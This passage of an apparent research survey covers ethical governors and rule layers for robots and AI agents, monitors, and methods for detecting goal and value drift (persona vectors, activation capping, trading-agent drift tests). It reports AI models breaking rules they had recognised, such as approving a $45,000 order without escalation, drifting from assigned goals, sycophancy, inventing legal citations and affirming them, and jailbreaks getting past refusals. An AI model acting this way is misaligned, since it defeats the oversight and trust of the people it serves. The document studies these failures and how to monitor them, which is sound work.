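On SAT, review corrected about two thirds of the errors on average and rarely made a right answer wrong. Exam scores also rose, but Claude Haiku's changes were consistent with guessing again. It got 11% of the questions right at first, and review made more than three quarters of those answers wrong while correcting a similar number of others. Gemini Pro, which started with more right answers, lost only about a quarter of them.

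Reviewing an answer can also make it worse when there is no definite error to find. When Claude Haiku reviewed its clues in Codenames, a word-association game, it changed them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. Two language models rated how easily someone could verify an answer to each task. Review tended to help more on tasks rated easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65, and on tasks that demanded more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54.

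None of these comparisons has a matched baseline, and Mirzaei's tests suggest that repeated sampling might have done as well in some of them. On SAT, an even simpler alternative is a few lines of code that check an assignment perfectly, and SOFAI-LM shows what a model can do with feedback from such a program. Self-review is likely to be most useful when the requirements are explicit but hard to check with code, such as the requirement that a summary cover all five of a report's recommendations.

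A model that lacks a fact can't correct its answer by checking it, but a monitor can sometimes detect the gap. If a model has learned nothing about a treaty, it will tend to spread its probability over several dates, which a monitor can read as low confidence. This signal doesn't appear when the model has learned the wrong date, because it puts most of its probability on that date, as it would on the right one. A second model may not catch the error if it learned the same wrong date.

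Low confidence about a fact is therefore a reason to look it up or abstain, but seldom to ask the model to think again. An invoice agent that reviews its work might well notice that its line items don't add up to the total, and correct the sum. But if it has the wrong bank details for a supplier, it needs to check the supplier file, however confident it is.

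## Ethical robots and agents governed by a rule layer

A system can check a bank account number against a supplier file, but it cannot look up whether a robot should bump into someone to keep them from falling into a hole. For questions like this, it needs standards of conduct that it can apply before it acts. Designers have tried lists of prohibitions, scores for predicted harm, ranked reasons, and written rules that a language model reads directly.

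### Prohibitions and predicted harm

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed the ethical governor in the late 2000s for armed military robots. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons, and checks each proposed use of lethal force against constraints that engineers encoded from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It permits force only if no constraint prohibits it and at least one order requires it. Suppose a drone has orders to attack fighters and finds them in a cemetery. If a constraint protects cemeteries, the governor blocks the attack, even if the target is valuable.

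Because the default is to do nothing, forgetting to encode an order is safer than forgetting a prohibition. The first mistake makes the drone hold fire when it could have attacked, while the second may let it kill someone it should have spared. The governor also needs correct information, since a rule protecting civilians won't protect a farmer the robot has classified as a fighter. Arkin's group demonstrated the design in simulated missions, which can show that the governor applies its constraints to the facts it receives, but not how often a real robot would get those facts right.

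Doing nothing is a poor default for a robot that could prevent an accident, so Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a consequence engine, which simulates each action open to the robot and compares the results. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the simulation also includes other agents and makes simplifying assumptions about how people move and where they are going. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a later version as identifying actions the robot should not take. But that version could also interrupt the robot's plan and set new goals, so it combined a monitor, a controller and a normative layer.

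*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the first trials, from 2014, which used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while another, which stood in for a human, headed for the hole. The first robot normally avoided collisions, but it could move into the other's path if its simulation predicted that the "human" would fall in, because a collision does less harm than a fall. The first robot never fell in, and in trials with only one "human", it diverted the "human" every time.

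The rescue shows that the engine can override an ordinary rule for a good reason. It was easier than a real rescue, though, because the "human" had its own collision avoidance and turned aside when the robot approached. A child running towards a pond might go round the robot and keep going.

The researchers also programmed two "humans" to head for the hole. This is harder for any robot that reconsiders its decision every cycle. Suppose two people, A and B, will each reach the hole in 4 seconds, and the robot is midway between their paths, 3 seconds from each. It sets off towards A. A second later, a small measurement error makes B look more urgent, so the robot turns round. B now has 3 seconds left, but the robot needs 4 to get there. If another error turns it back after one more second, it is in the middle again, 3 seconds from both people, who have 2 seconds left. Both fall in, although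 the robot could have saved either one.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* identifies the underlying weakness, which is that if the world changes while the robot pursues its new goal, the engine may set yet another goal that takes priority. A rule such as "prevent harm" gives no reason to prefer A or B, so noise determines which one the robot chooses. One remedy is to make the robot keep its choice unless another becomes better by a clear margin, much as the monitor of the balanced pole left a gap between its two switching points. But the robot may then respond late when A stops walking and no longer needs help.

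### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested a similar layer in a guessing game. Two humanoid robots shared an arena with two buttons, one carrying a reward and the other a penalty. One robot played a human who didn't know which button was which. The other had that information, and about once a second its ethical layer compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button.

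The layer inferred the "human's" goal from the direction of travel, predicted where both players would end up after each action, and gave each player a score,

q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the player's final distance in metres from the wrong button. A player who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away scores almost 1. A single line of code determined how these scores combined into the value of an action. By changing that line, the researchers produced three robots.

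| Robot | Value of an action | "Human" heads for the right button | "Human" heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does not interfere | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walks to the right button itself | Walks to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The published traces show only three runs for each combination of robot and starting choice, but the argument doesn't depend on a success rate. The aggressive robot used the same predictions as the ethical one, including the prediction that the "human" would trust its pointing. The layer could not detect the changed line of code because it used that line to evaluate everything else.

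Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots authenticate their rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and they call for legislation. The server could still catch accidental changes. A few test situations with known answers could also catch them, since a robot with an inverted score would fail the tests immediately.

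They also warn that without legislation, developing ethical robots will make malpractice more likely. The experiment shows that once the prediction software exists, converting an ethical robot into a harmful one takes very little work. It doesn't establish that ethical robots make malpractice more likely, since a designer who wanted a harmful robot could write the software without building an ethical one first.

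### Ranked reasons in GRACE

A single score also hides why one action was chosen over another. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues call this the flattening problem in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026). When one neural network both pursues a goal and respects moral limits, nobody can inspect, test or challenge the limits separately.

GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) has three modules. The Moral Module decides which types of action are permissible, using logical reasoning that people can read. The Decision-Making Module contains the original AI agent and chooses a specific action that serves its goal. The Guard checks the action and blocks it if its type is not permissible. A Moral Advisor outside the system, who may be a user, an overseer or a committee, corrects mistakes and has the final say.

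The Moral Module's knowledge consists of defaults, which Jahn and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. A default has the form

P(X) → φ(X),

which means that if P is true of X, there is a reason to do φ. Defaults can conflict, so the module also stores a ranking. A default that loses to a higher one in one case still counts in others.

The worked example is an imaginary AI therapist. It starts with two default reasons, one to protect private information and a stronger one to follow a wish the patient expresses. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the Moral Module requires the agent to protect it, and the agent does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the harm was foreseeable and that the agent should have reported it. The module adds a third default, a reason to report foreseeable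 harm, and ranks it above the privacy default.

In the next case, the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The theory now contains a reason to report the danger and a reason to respect the patient's request, but does not rank them. GRACE treats both actions as permissible and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module, which can estimate how serious the risk is and whether an intervention would succeed.

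This is a strange place to put the hardest moral decision in the example, since the design is meant to keep such decisions separate from the pursuit of goals. If the agent's goal is to keep patients in therapy, it may learn that patients leave after it reports them. The Guard would approve its silence, because following the patient's wish is permissible. It would be safer to send every unranked conflict to the Moral Advisor, with a fixed rule for emergencies when nobody answers in time.

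If the agent decides to report the danger, it proposes a phone call, which the Guard can reject if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service. Blocking a call to a wrong number is easier than making sure somebody calls the right one. Schneider showed that no monitor can enforce an open-ended duty, so the duty to report needs a deadline and a fallback that makes the call when the deadline passes.

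The logic also depends on facts that another part of the system must supply. To apply the third default, the system has to recognise from a message that harm is foreseeable. This is easy when a threat is explicit, but the system may miss a veiled threat and then take the wrong action even though its reasoning is valid.

### How the reasons change

The revision method comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning agents. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), an agent stands idle while someone drowns. A "moral judge" then reports that the agent had a duty to rescue the person, and gives the reason for that duty. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), the agent checks whether it already has the corresponding default rule. If it does but ranked another rule higher, it reverses the order.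 Its reasoning will agree with the judge's in any later situation with the same morally relevant facts.

This guarantee is useful but narrow, because a new situation may contain a relevant fact that the theory lacks. The agent also learns about a gap only after it has done something wrong, which is serious when the error is a missed rescue. Human judges may disagree. If one reviewer ranks a patient's wish above reporting and another reverses that ranking, the agent's conduct depends on who reviewed it last. Baum and colleagues recognise the danger of inconsistent feedback, and for their first implementation they planned an automatic judge, for example one with a hand-written theory. A test with an automatic judge can show that the agent learns the judge's rules, but not that feedback from real people produces good rules.

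When something goes wrong in GRACE, the Moral Module can use its record of what it permitted to determine whether its own rules were at fault or whether the agent broke them and the Guard failed to detect it. This would be much harder to establish with a single neural network.

So far there are two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are developing the full system and report no error rates. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably the agent follows its constraints, and how well the system takes advice from real overseers.

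### Rules that a model consults

*Think Before You Act*, the April 2026 paper whose four levels of rules appeared in the invoice example, leaves the moral reasoning to the language model. Its "neurocognitive" design imitates how people pause to consider the rules before they act. Before any consequential action, the model identifies what it intends to do, reviews the rules that apply and reasons about them. It then proceeds, corrects its plan, or escalates the decision to a person.

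*Think Before You Act* tested the design on software that runs a supermarket company's supply chain. One global rule forbids irreversible actions without human confirmation. A workflow rule requires human approval for orders above $10,000, an agent-specific rule limits the forecasting agent to reading data, and a situational rule requires human review of every change of supplier during a disruption. An action must satisfy all the rules that apply. The researchers ran each of four scenarios ten times with different wording.

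| Scenario | Correct response | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| Submit an order for $45,000 | Escalate | 9 of 10 |
| Contact an unverified supplier | Correct the plan | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 |

The paper emphasises that all 19 escalations were justified, meaning there were no false alarms. But the model caught only 19 of the 20 cases it should have escalated, missing an order for $45,000. In both failed runs, the model retrieved the right rules and recognised the problem, but then reasoned its way to a decision that broke those rules. The paper compares this to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who can recite a rule but fail to follow it. With only 40 runs, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 17%.

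None of the scenarios tests the principle that the more general rule takes precedence when rules conflict, because in each one the response that satisfies the strictest rule also satisfies the others.

The rules are outside the model only in that a separate server stores them. A program copies the relevant ones into the model's prompt, along with an instruction to check them before acting (the paper's "enforcement block"). The model then interprets the rules and decides whether its own plan complies. If it wrongly decides to proceed, no independent check can stop the order. The paper acknowledges that the model's decisions can vary from run to run and that a malicious input might cause it to break a rule. It recommends adding a deterministic layer where certainty is essential.

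It nevertheless concludes that rules embedded in an agent's reasoning produce more robust compliance than rules enforced from outside, as they are said to do in human organisations. The experiment doesn't test this, because no comparison system enforced the same rules from outside. The only baseline was an agent without the rules, used to measure the delay the rules added, which averaged 0.65 seconds per action.

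Outside enforcement would probably work better for most of these rules. A few lines of code can compare $45,000 with $10,000 or look up a supplier in a register, and give the same answer every time. Results from Wang's MIRROR benchmark also suggest this, since instructing models to use information about their weaknesses helped far less than having a program use it for them.

Having a model interpret rules is more valuable when the rules are hard to code, such as "don't exploit a supplier in financial trouble". The paper claims that the agent interpreted its rules flexibly when it declined to contact an unverified supplier after a misleading request. But the rule permits contact only with suppliers in the register, so it covers this case exactly.

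### Whether the judge must be separate

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that a system can't govern itself, even if its internal checks work perfectly. The paper compares this to a football team officiating at its own match, which wouldn't count as refereeing however accurate the team's calls were. Auditing, drug approval, bank supervision and professional licensing all assign judgment to someone other than the party being judged, often because earlier arrangements had failed.

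The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. One, about legitimacy, is that outsiders can't verify a company's account of its own AI system if the company supplies all the evidence, however skilled its staff are. This claim is persuasive whatever the layer's error rate.

The other is about reliability. Sawaf argues that when a system evaluates itself, the failures of the evaluator and the evaluated are "correlated by construction", so if the system drifts, the evaluation drifts with it. Some correlation is likely, but it may be only partial. When Stav and colleagues had models review their own answers to logic puzzles, the models corrected about two thirds of their errors. Self-evaluation can therefore reduce errors on some tasks, even if it gives outsiders no independent assurance.

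Separation doesn't guarantee independence either. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was a separate firm, but it earned large fees from Enron. An outside AI monitor could also lack independence if its supplier depended on the developer for business, or if both systems had learned the same mistakes. Sawaf allows that self-evaluation can be reliable if the evaluator's failures are independent of the system's. A designer should therefore measure how often the two fail together instead of inferring it from whether the evaluator is inside or outside the system.

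Sawaf proposes a judgement layer between the AI system and its users. An outside body would run it, and it would inspect every request and response before letting it through. Sawaf hasn't tested it. Sawaf also complains that regulators see only what a system produces, not the processes that produce it. The layer would act much sooner than a regulator, but it wouldn't have access to those processes either, only to inputs and outputs. Sawaf says that outside oversight can have deeper access and leaves the technical details to a later paper.

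### Whether an optimiser can follow a norm

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that any system driven wholly by optimisation, including language models trained on human feedback, is incapable of following norms. If so, these systems would need an external rule layer.

According to Sarma, a system can follow norms only if it refuses to trade some boundaries for anything else, and stops when one is threatened without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. But training on human feedback combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single reward. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. An optimiser also never really stops, because even a refusal is an output chosen for its score. Sarma concludes that more training can increase the penalty for crossing a boundary but can't make the system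 treat the boundary as absolute.

The mathematics doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If satisfaction can never add more than 10 points, the system will never give up 100 points of accuracy for it. A program can also rank actions by the number of rules they break and use satisfaction only to break ties. Sarma replies that any such ranking has a point at which the system stops improving the first objective and turns to the second, and that this point reveals how much of one it will trade for the other. Here that point is zero violations, and the system won't accept a violation for any gain in satisfaction.

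The reply is stronger when outcomes are uncertain, because nearly every action then carries some small risk of breaking a rule. The system must either accept a small risk, such as one in a million, or never act. Accepting that risk is a kind of trade, but conscientious doctors also accept small risks when they treat patients.

The inference from how a model is trained to how it behaves is also doubtful. A language model in use calculates probabilities for the next token with a network that past optimisation has shaped. It doesn't look up the reward for each possible answer. Sarma makes the same distinction for people, arguing that evolution optimised them but left them with mechanisms that don't themselves maximise anything. If natural selection could produce a mechanism that respects boundaries, the argument is incomplete without a reason why training could not.

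Sarma does have evidence that current models don't reliably keep to their boundaries. Models agree with users' false statements, and cleverly worded prompts get past their refusals. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and when they asked it to verify the decisions, it answered that they were real. These failures are a good reason not to rely on a model's restraint alone, but they don't show that every optimised system must fail the same way.

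Sarma thinks GRACE confirms the argument, since its designers had to put the moral reasoning outside the optimising agent. Sarma adds that external rules only manage an instrument and don't turn it into an agent that follows norms. This distinction matters little for reliability, because a patient in danger needs somebody to make the call, whether or not the system that makes it counts as an agent.

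### What checks the normative layer

If an AI system needs a normative layer to check it, that layer seems to need its own checker, and so on without end. The altered line of code in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot shows that this is a practical problem. In Sarma's more general version, a monitor that reasons about whether the system has gone wrong may rely on the same faculties that have gone wrong, so it needs a second monitor, which needs a third.

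Sarma's own answer is an alarm that doesn't reason. An engineering example is the watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer if its program stops sending a regular signal. This ends the regress because the circuit is simple enough to test thoroughly. But a watchdog timer detects only that a program has frozen, and a program that kept running while paying a thief would still send the signal. Deciding that a message reveals a danger, or that an invoice is fraudulent, requires some interpretation, so an alarm that doesn't reason can enforce only the crudest norms.

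Fixed rules are a less extreme way to end the regress. A company can write a short list of rules, store it where the agent can't change it, and have people read it. The rules don't need a monitor to keep them from changing, but any error in them is permanent. Jahn and colleagues object that a fixed list would have to capture the moral complexity of a situation in advance, which is hardly possible for a general-purpose system.

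Another reply is to let people revise the rules, as GRACE does through its Moral Advisor. This lets them correct errors, but people make mistakes too, and repeated revisions can shift the standards. Reviewers also need enough time to think. A manager who receives 240 escalations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. Sarma warns that reviewers under such pressure stop exercising judgment and only check whether the output looks right. Human review then catches very little, even though it is still formally part of the process.

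Formal verification uses mathematics to check that software has a stated property in every case that a model of the software covers. Researchers verified the first consequence engine this way. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, they replaced its numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether the human or the robot suffered it.

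*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a property that such a proof can establish. Suppose a person is walking towards something dangerous, and the robot's planner suggests several points at which to intercept them. Asimov's first law, that a robot may not let a human come to harm, ranks these points by how far they keep the person from the danger. The proof shows that the robot never chooses a point when another ranks higher.

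A proof like this would catch an inverted score, as long as the specification ranked the outcomes correctly. It would not catch an error in that ranking, or a wrong prediction that the person will stop walking. With verification, people have to judge whether the specification is right instead of checking the software, which is progress because a specification is usually much shorter.

### Following the rules and having the right ones

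The AI therapist followed its rules correctly when it did nothing. The patient's location was private, and the only default that applied protected it. A better Guard would not have prevented this failure, because the fault was in the rules.

The supermarket's rules contain a less dramatic example. The global rule in *Think Before You Act* lists purchase orders among the irreversible actions that need human confirmation. Since an action must satisfy every rule, even a $500 order needs a person's approval, and the $10,000 threshold has no effect. Either the threshold is unnecessary or the global rule is too broad, in which case managers will get too many requests. The paper counts a decision as correct if it follows the rules, so an agent could decide correctly in all 40 runs without revealing the problem.

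Compliance and the quality of the rules therefore need separate tests. A log of decisions is enough to measure compliance. To judge the rules, somebody has to decide, independently of them, what the system should have done. For the AI therapist, experienced clinicians could read 300 simulated conversations and record the right response before seeing what the system did.

Suppose the system disagreed with the clinicians in 30 conversations. The agent might have broken its rules in 6 of them, missed a fact such as a veiled threat in 9, and followed the rules to a bad result in the other 15. Stricter enforcement could fix at most the first 6. The clinicians would sometimes disagree with one another, and how often they did would show how many of the 15 were clear mistakes and how many were hard cases without an agreed answer.

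## Detecting and correcting drift in values and goals

A system that starts out following good rules can behave differently after a long conversation, a thousand steps of work or a round of retraining. Researchers call all of these changes drift, but each needs a different measurement.

A language model's character can change within a conversation. Its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same, so the change must come from the text it is responding to. To detect the change, a monitor has to compare the model's answers or internal activity with those of the same model in a fresh conversation. In goal drift, an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal during a long task. To measure this, researchers need a record of the agent's actions, a goal clear enough to score them against, and preferably a comparison run without the pressures that might cause drift. Further training does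 change the weights. To find out what effect it had, researchers have to ask the old and new models the same questions, including some unrelated to the training.

For example, an invoice agent might become chatty after an hour with a friendly clerk, start clearing the backlog instead of checking accounts, or approve invoices too readily after training on last year's approvals. Starting a new conversation would stop the chattiness, and probably the neglect of accounts too if the agent didn't carry over its notes, but it wouldn't reverse the effect of the training.

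### A direction for each trait

As a language model processes text, each stage of its network produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A persona vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Chen and colleagues introduced the persona vector method in 2025 work at Anthropic. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues describe its steps in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

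1. Researchers write two contrasting instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. The model answers the same questions under both instructions.
3. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail either test.
4. They average the model's activity at one stage of the network over the remaining answers in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

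The result is v = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ is the average activity with the trait and h⁻ the average without it.

Real activity has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the sycophantic answers average (5, 2) and the others (1, −1), then v = (4, 3), which has length 5. To monitor a new answer with activity (3, 1), a program computes its projection, or how far it lies along v:

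(3 × 4 + 1 × 3)/5 = 3.

The sycophantic average has a projection of 5.2 and the other average has 0.2, so this answer is about halfway between them. To counteract the trait, the program can subtract two units along v, which changes the activity to (1.4, −0.2) and the projection to 1.

Monitoring can also show what further training has done. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that followed training on a narrow task. Adding activity along a vector produced the bad behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. The vectors therefore affect the model's behaviour, unlike the confidence signals that Xie's agents ignored.

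### What steering does to other behaviour

Researchers can also use a persona vector during training, in a method called preventative steering. They add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains, then remove it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained the models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table gives the scores after they repeated the training with the strongest steering. Its last column shows how often attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded after the hallucination training.

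| Model | Sycophancy score with steering | Hallucination score with steering | Successful attacks, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering prevented only part of the change, and very little of the hallucination in Llama. It did little harm to ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the researchers increased the steering, and the answers stayed coherent.

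But the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. This side effect was beneficial, perhaps because the steering offset damage that the training data had done to the models' refusals. Some side effects of the sycophancy vector were harmful. The larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59% on one test, although its score on another safety test improved. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes could be noise.

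Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors while the original models were answering. This pushed every trait score below 6%, but subtracting the hallucination vector cut Llama's coherence to 40%. They did not try subtraction on the retrained models, so the test doesn't show whether subtraction can repair existing drift. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, concludes that persona vectors are more useful for mapping a model's behaviour than for adjusting it.

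### Distance from the assistant

A developer who doesn't know which trait will change could monitor how far a model has moved from its usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions per role. The axis is

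v = (average activity as the ordinary assistant) − (average activity across the roles).

A high projection on this axis means that the model is behaving like its usual assistant. A statistical search for the direction along which the roles differed most found a similar one in all three models, so the axis isn't just a product of the subtraction. Other directions may also be suitable, and *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only for measurement.

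To see which conversations cause drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They were furthest from that end after the simulated users disclosed emotional distress, pressed them to describe their inner experience, or asked them to write in a particular voice.

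The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous answer. These models were largely responding to the latest message, rather than sliding slowly as the word "drift" suggests. A user may therefore keep a model away from its usual character by continuing to send distressed messages.

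A model's distance from the assistant end of the axis only partly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked harmful questions, its position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which explains 15 to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

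### Capping the activity

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, changes the activity only when the model moves too far along the axis. If v has length 1 and h is the current activity, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h·v is the projection and τ the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

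The projection is the monitoring layer, the correction is the control layer, and the threshold τ is a very small normative layer, all inside one model. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the assistant's typical value. This is fairly strict, since much ordinary activity presumably falls slightly below that value and is corrected.

In tests on Qwen and Llama, 1,100 prompts told the model to play a harmful character. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. At those rates, between a quarter and just over a third of the prompts would still succeed with capping.

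The result may somewhat overstate how well capping works, because the researchers chose which stages to cap and the value of τ using the same prompts and benchmarks. The benchmarks also didn't test fiction or role-play, where the task is to leave the assistant's character. A novelist who wants a convincing villain might notice a decline in quality that these scores don't measure.

The 60% figure also measures resistance to deliberate manipulation, not drift over a conversation. Lu and colleagues offer case studies of drift. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's growing delusions about AI sentience, and in another, Llama endorsed an isolated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen expressed appropriate doubt, and Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. A larger trial could compare capping, a written reminder and no intervention over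 several hundred such conversations.

### A change of tone in coding sessions

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations were short. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real work sessions, mostly coding, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and deleted the copy so that the question couldn't affect the work. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length.

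In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models sounded less like the usual assistant after real work than after filler, scoring at least 0.3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3. The change appeared early and did not build up steadily. Shortening the conversation history to save space, as coding tools do automatically, made almost no difference.

In a typical change, a model named Python as its favourite language instead of explaining that it had no preferences. This is a change of tone, and calling it a change of values would overstate it. The size of the shift also depends on the judge. Five models scored the answers across the wider set of sessions, and they disagreed even about whether the average shift was positive or negative.

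### Agents with a portfolio to manage

Goal drift is easier to score because the agent's actions leave a record. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of investments at a fictional firm. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and each group of stocks served only one of these goals. They then gave the agent news articles and emails that promoted the other goal without ordering it to switch.

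The main measure is

drift through actions = φ(baseline) − φ(test),

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that serve its goal. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2. Changes in the other direction count as zero. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much the agent leaves in the wrong stocks when it should have sold them.

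All four models drifted when given a short instruction to maximise profit, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally the more capable models, drifted most. Scores were lower, from 0.25 to 0.37, when the goal was to cut emissions. A more emphatic instruction, which described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift for both goals.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, sometimes after more than 90,000 tokens of work, though in the hardest cases it didn't sell quite all the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

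Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted simply because their instructions were too far back in the context. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of replies. These results suggest that agents imitate their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

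### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025. All of them kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, typically identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

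Replacing a weak agent with a better one may therefore not correct the drift if the new agent reads the old transcript. It would probably be safer to give the new agent the written goal and a verified list of current holdings.

The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent only had to rank patients, nearly all of the newer models recovered from the same kind of handover.

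### Reminders and supervisors

Some apparent drift is just confusion about the instructions. In the trading test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

Reminders during a task also help. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns of conversations in which a model played a customer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reminders lowered the estimated level at which divergence from a reference model settled from 20.4 to 17.6. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, a single exchange of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's usual tone in nearly every model. But a similar exchange that didn't mention the assistant's character worked just as well for restoring compliance with output formats, so the content of a reminder may matter less than the interruption.

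*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that need different repairs. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the model is working from. In binding drift, the goal is in the text, but the model no longer connects it to the thing it concerns. If a summary of an invoice agent's work leaves out the rule against paying unconfirmed accounts, a reminder of the rule should help. If the agent has the rule but loses track of which account is unconfirmed, it needs a record that links the rule to that account.

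Newer models still lose constraints. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that when agents resumed a task, they sometimes stopped following safety constraints from earlier in the history. The failure appeared in all seven models tested and reached 11.5% on GPT-5.5.

A supervisor could catch such failures while the work is in progress. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents don't always follow their plans, and that a check at the end may find a deviation only after much wasted work. It proposes training a separate agent to detect and correct drift while the agents work. Drift is hard to detect because each step towards the wrong goal can look reasonable by itself.

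*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a monitor that checks whether an agent's work so far still fits its authorised role, its goal and the evidence it received. With the two larger models tested as monitors, its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 93% on every benchmark. Its "benign coverage" was at least 95.8%. If benign coverage is the share of normal runs the monitor accepted, the false alarm rate could be as high as 4.2%. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 416 false alarms in 10,000 runs of which 100 drifted. Even if it caught all 100, about four in five alarms would be false.

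### Obedience and values

None of these experiments measures values directly. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in the instructions, and they make no claims about the models' internal workings. An agent might buy the wrong stock because it misread its instructions, copied its earlier trades or gave the environment more weight than its instructions, and only the last of these reasons involves values.

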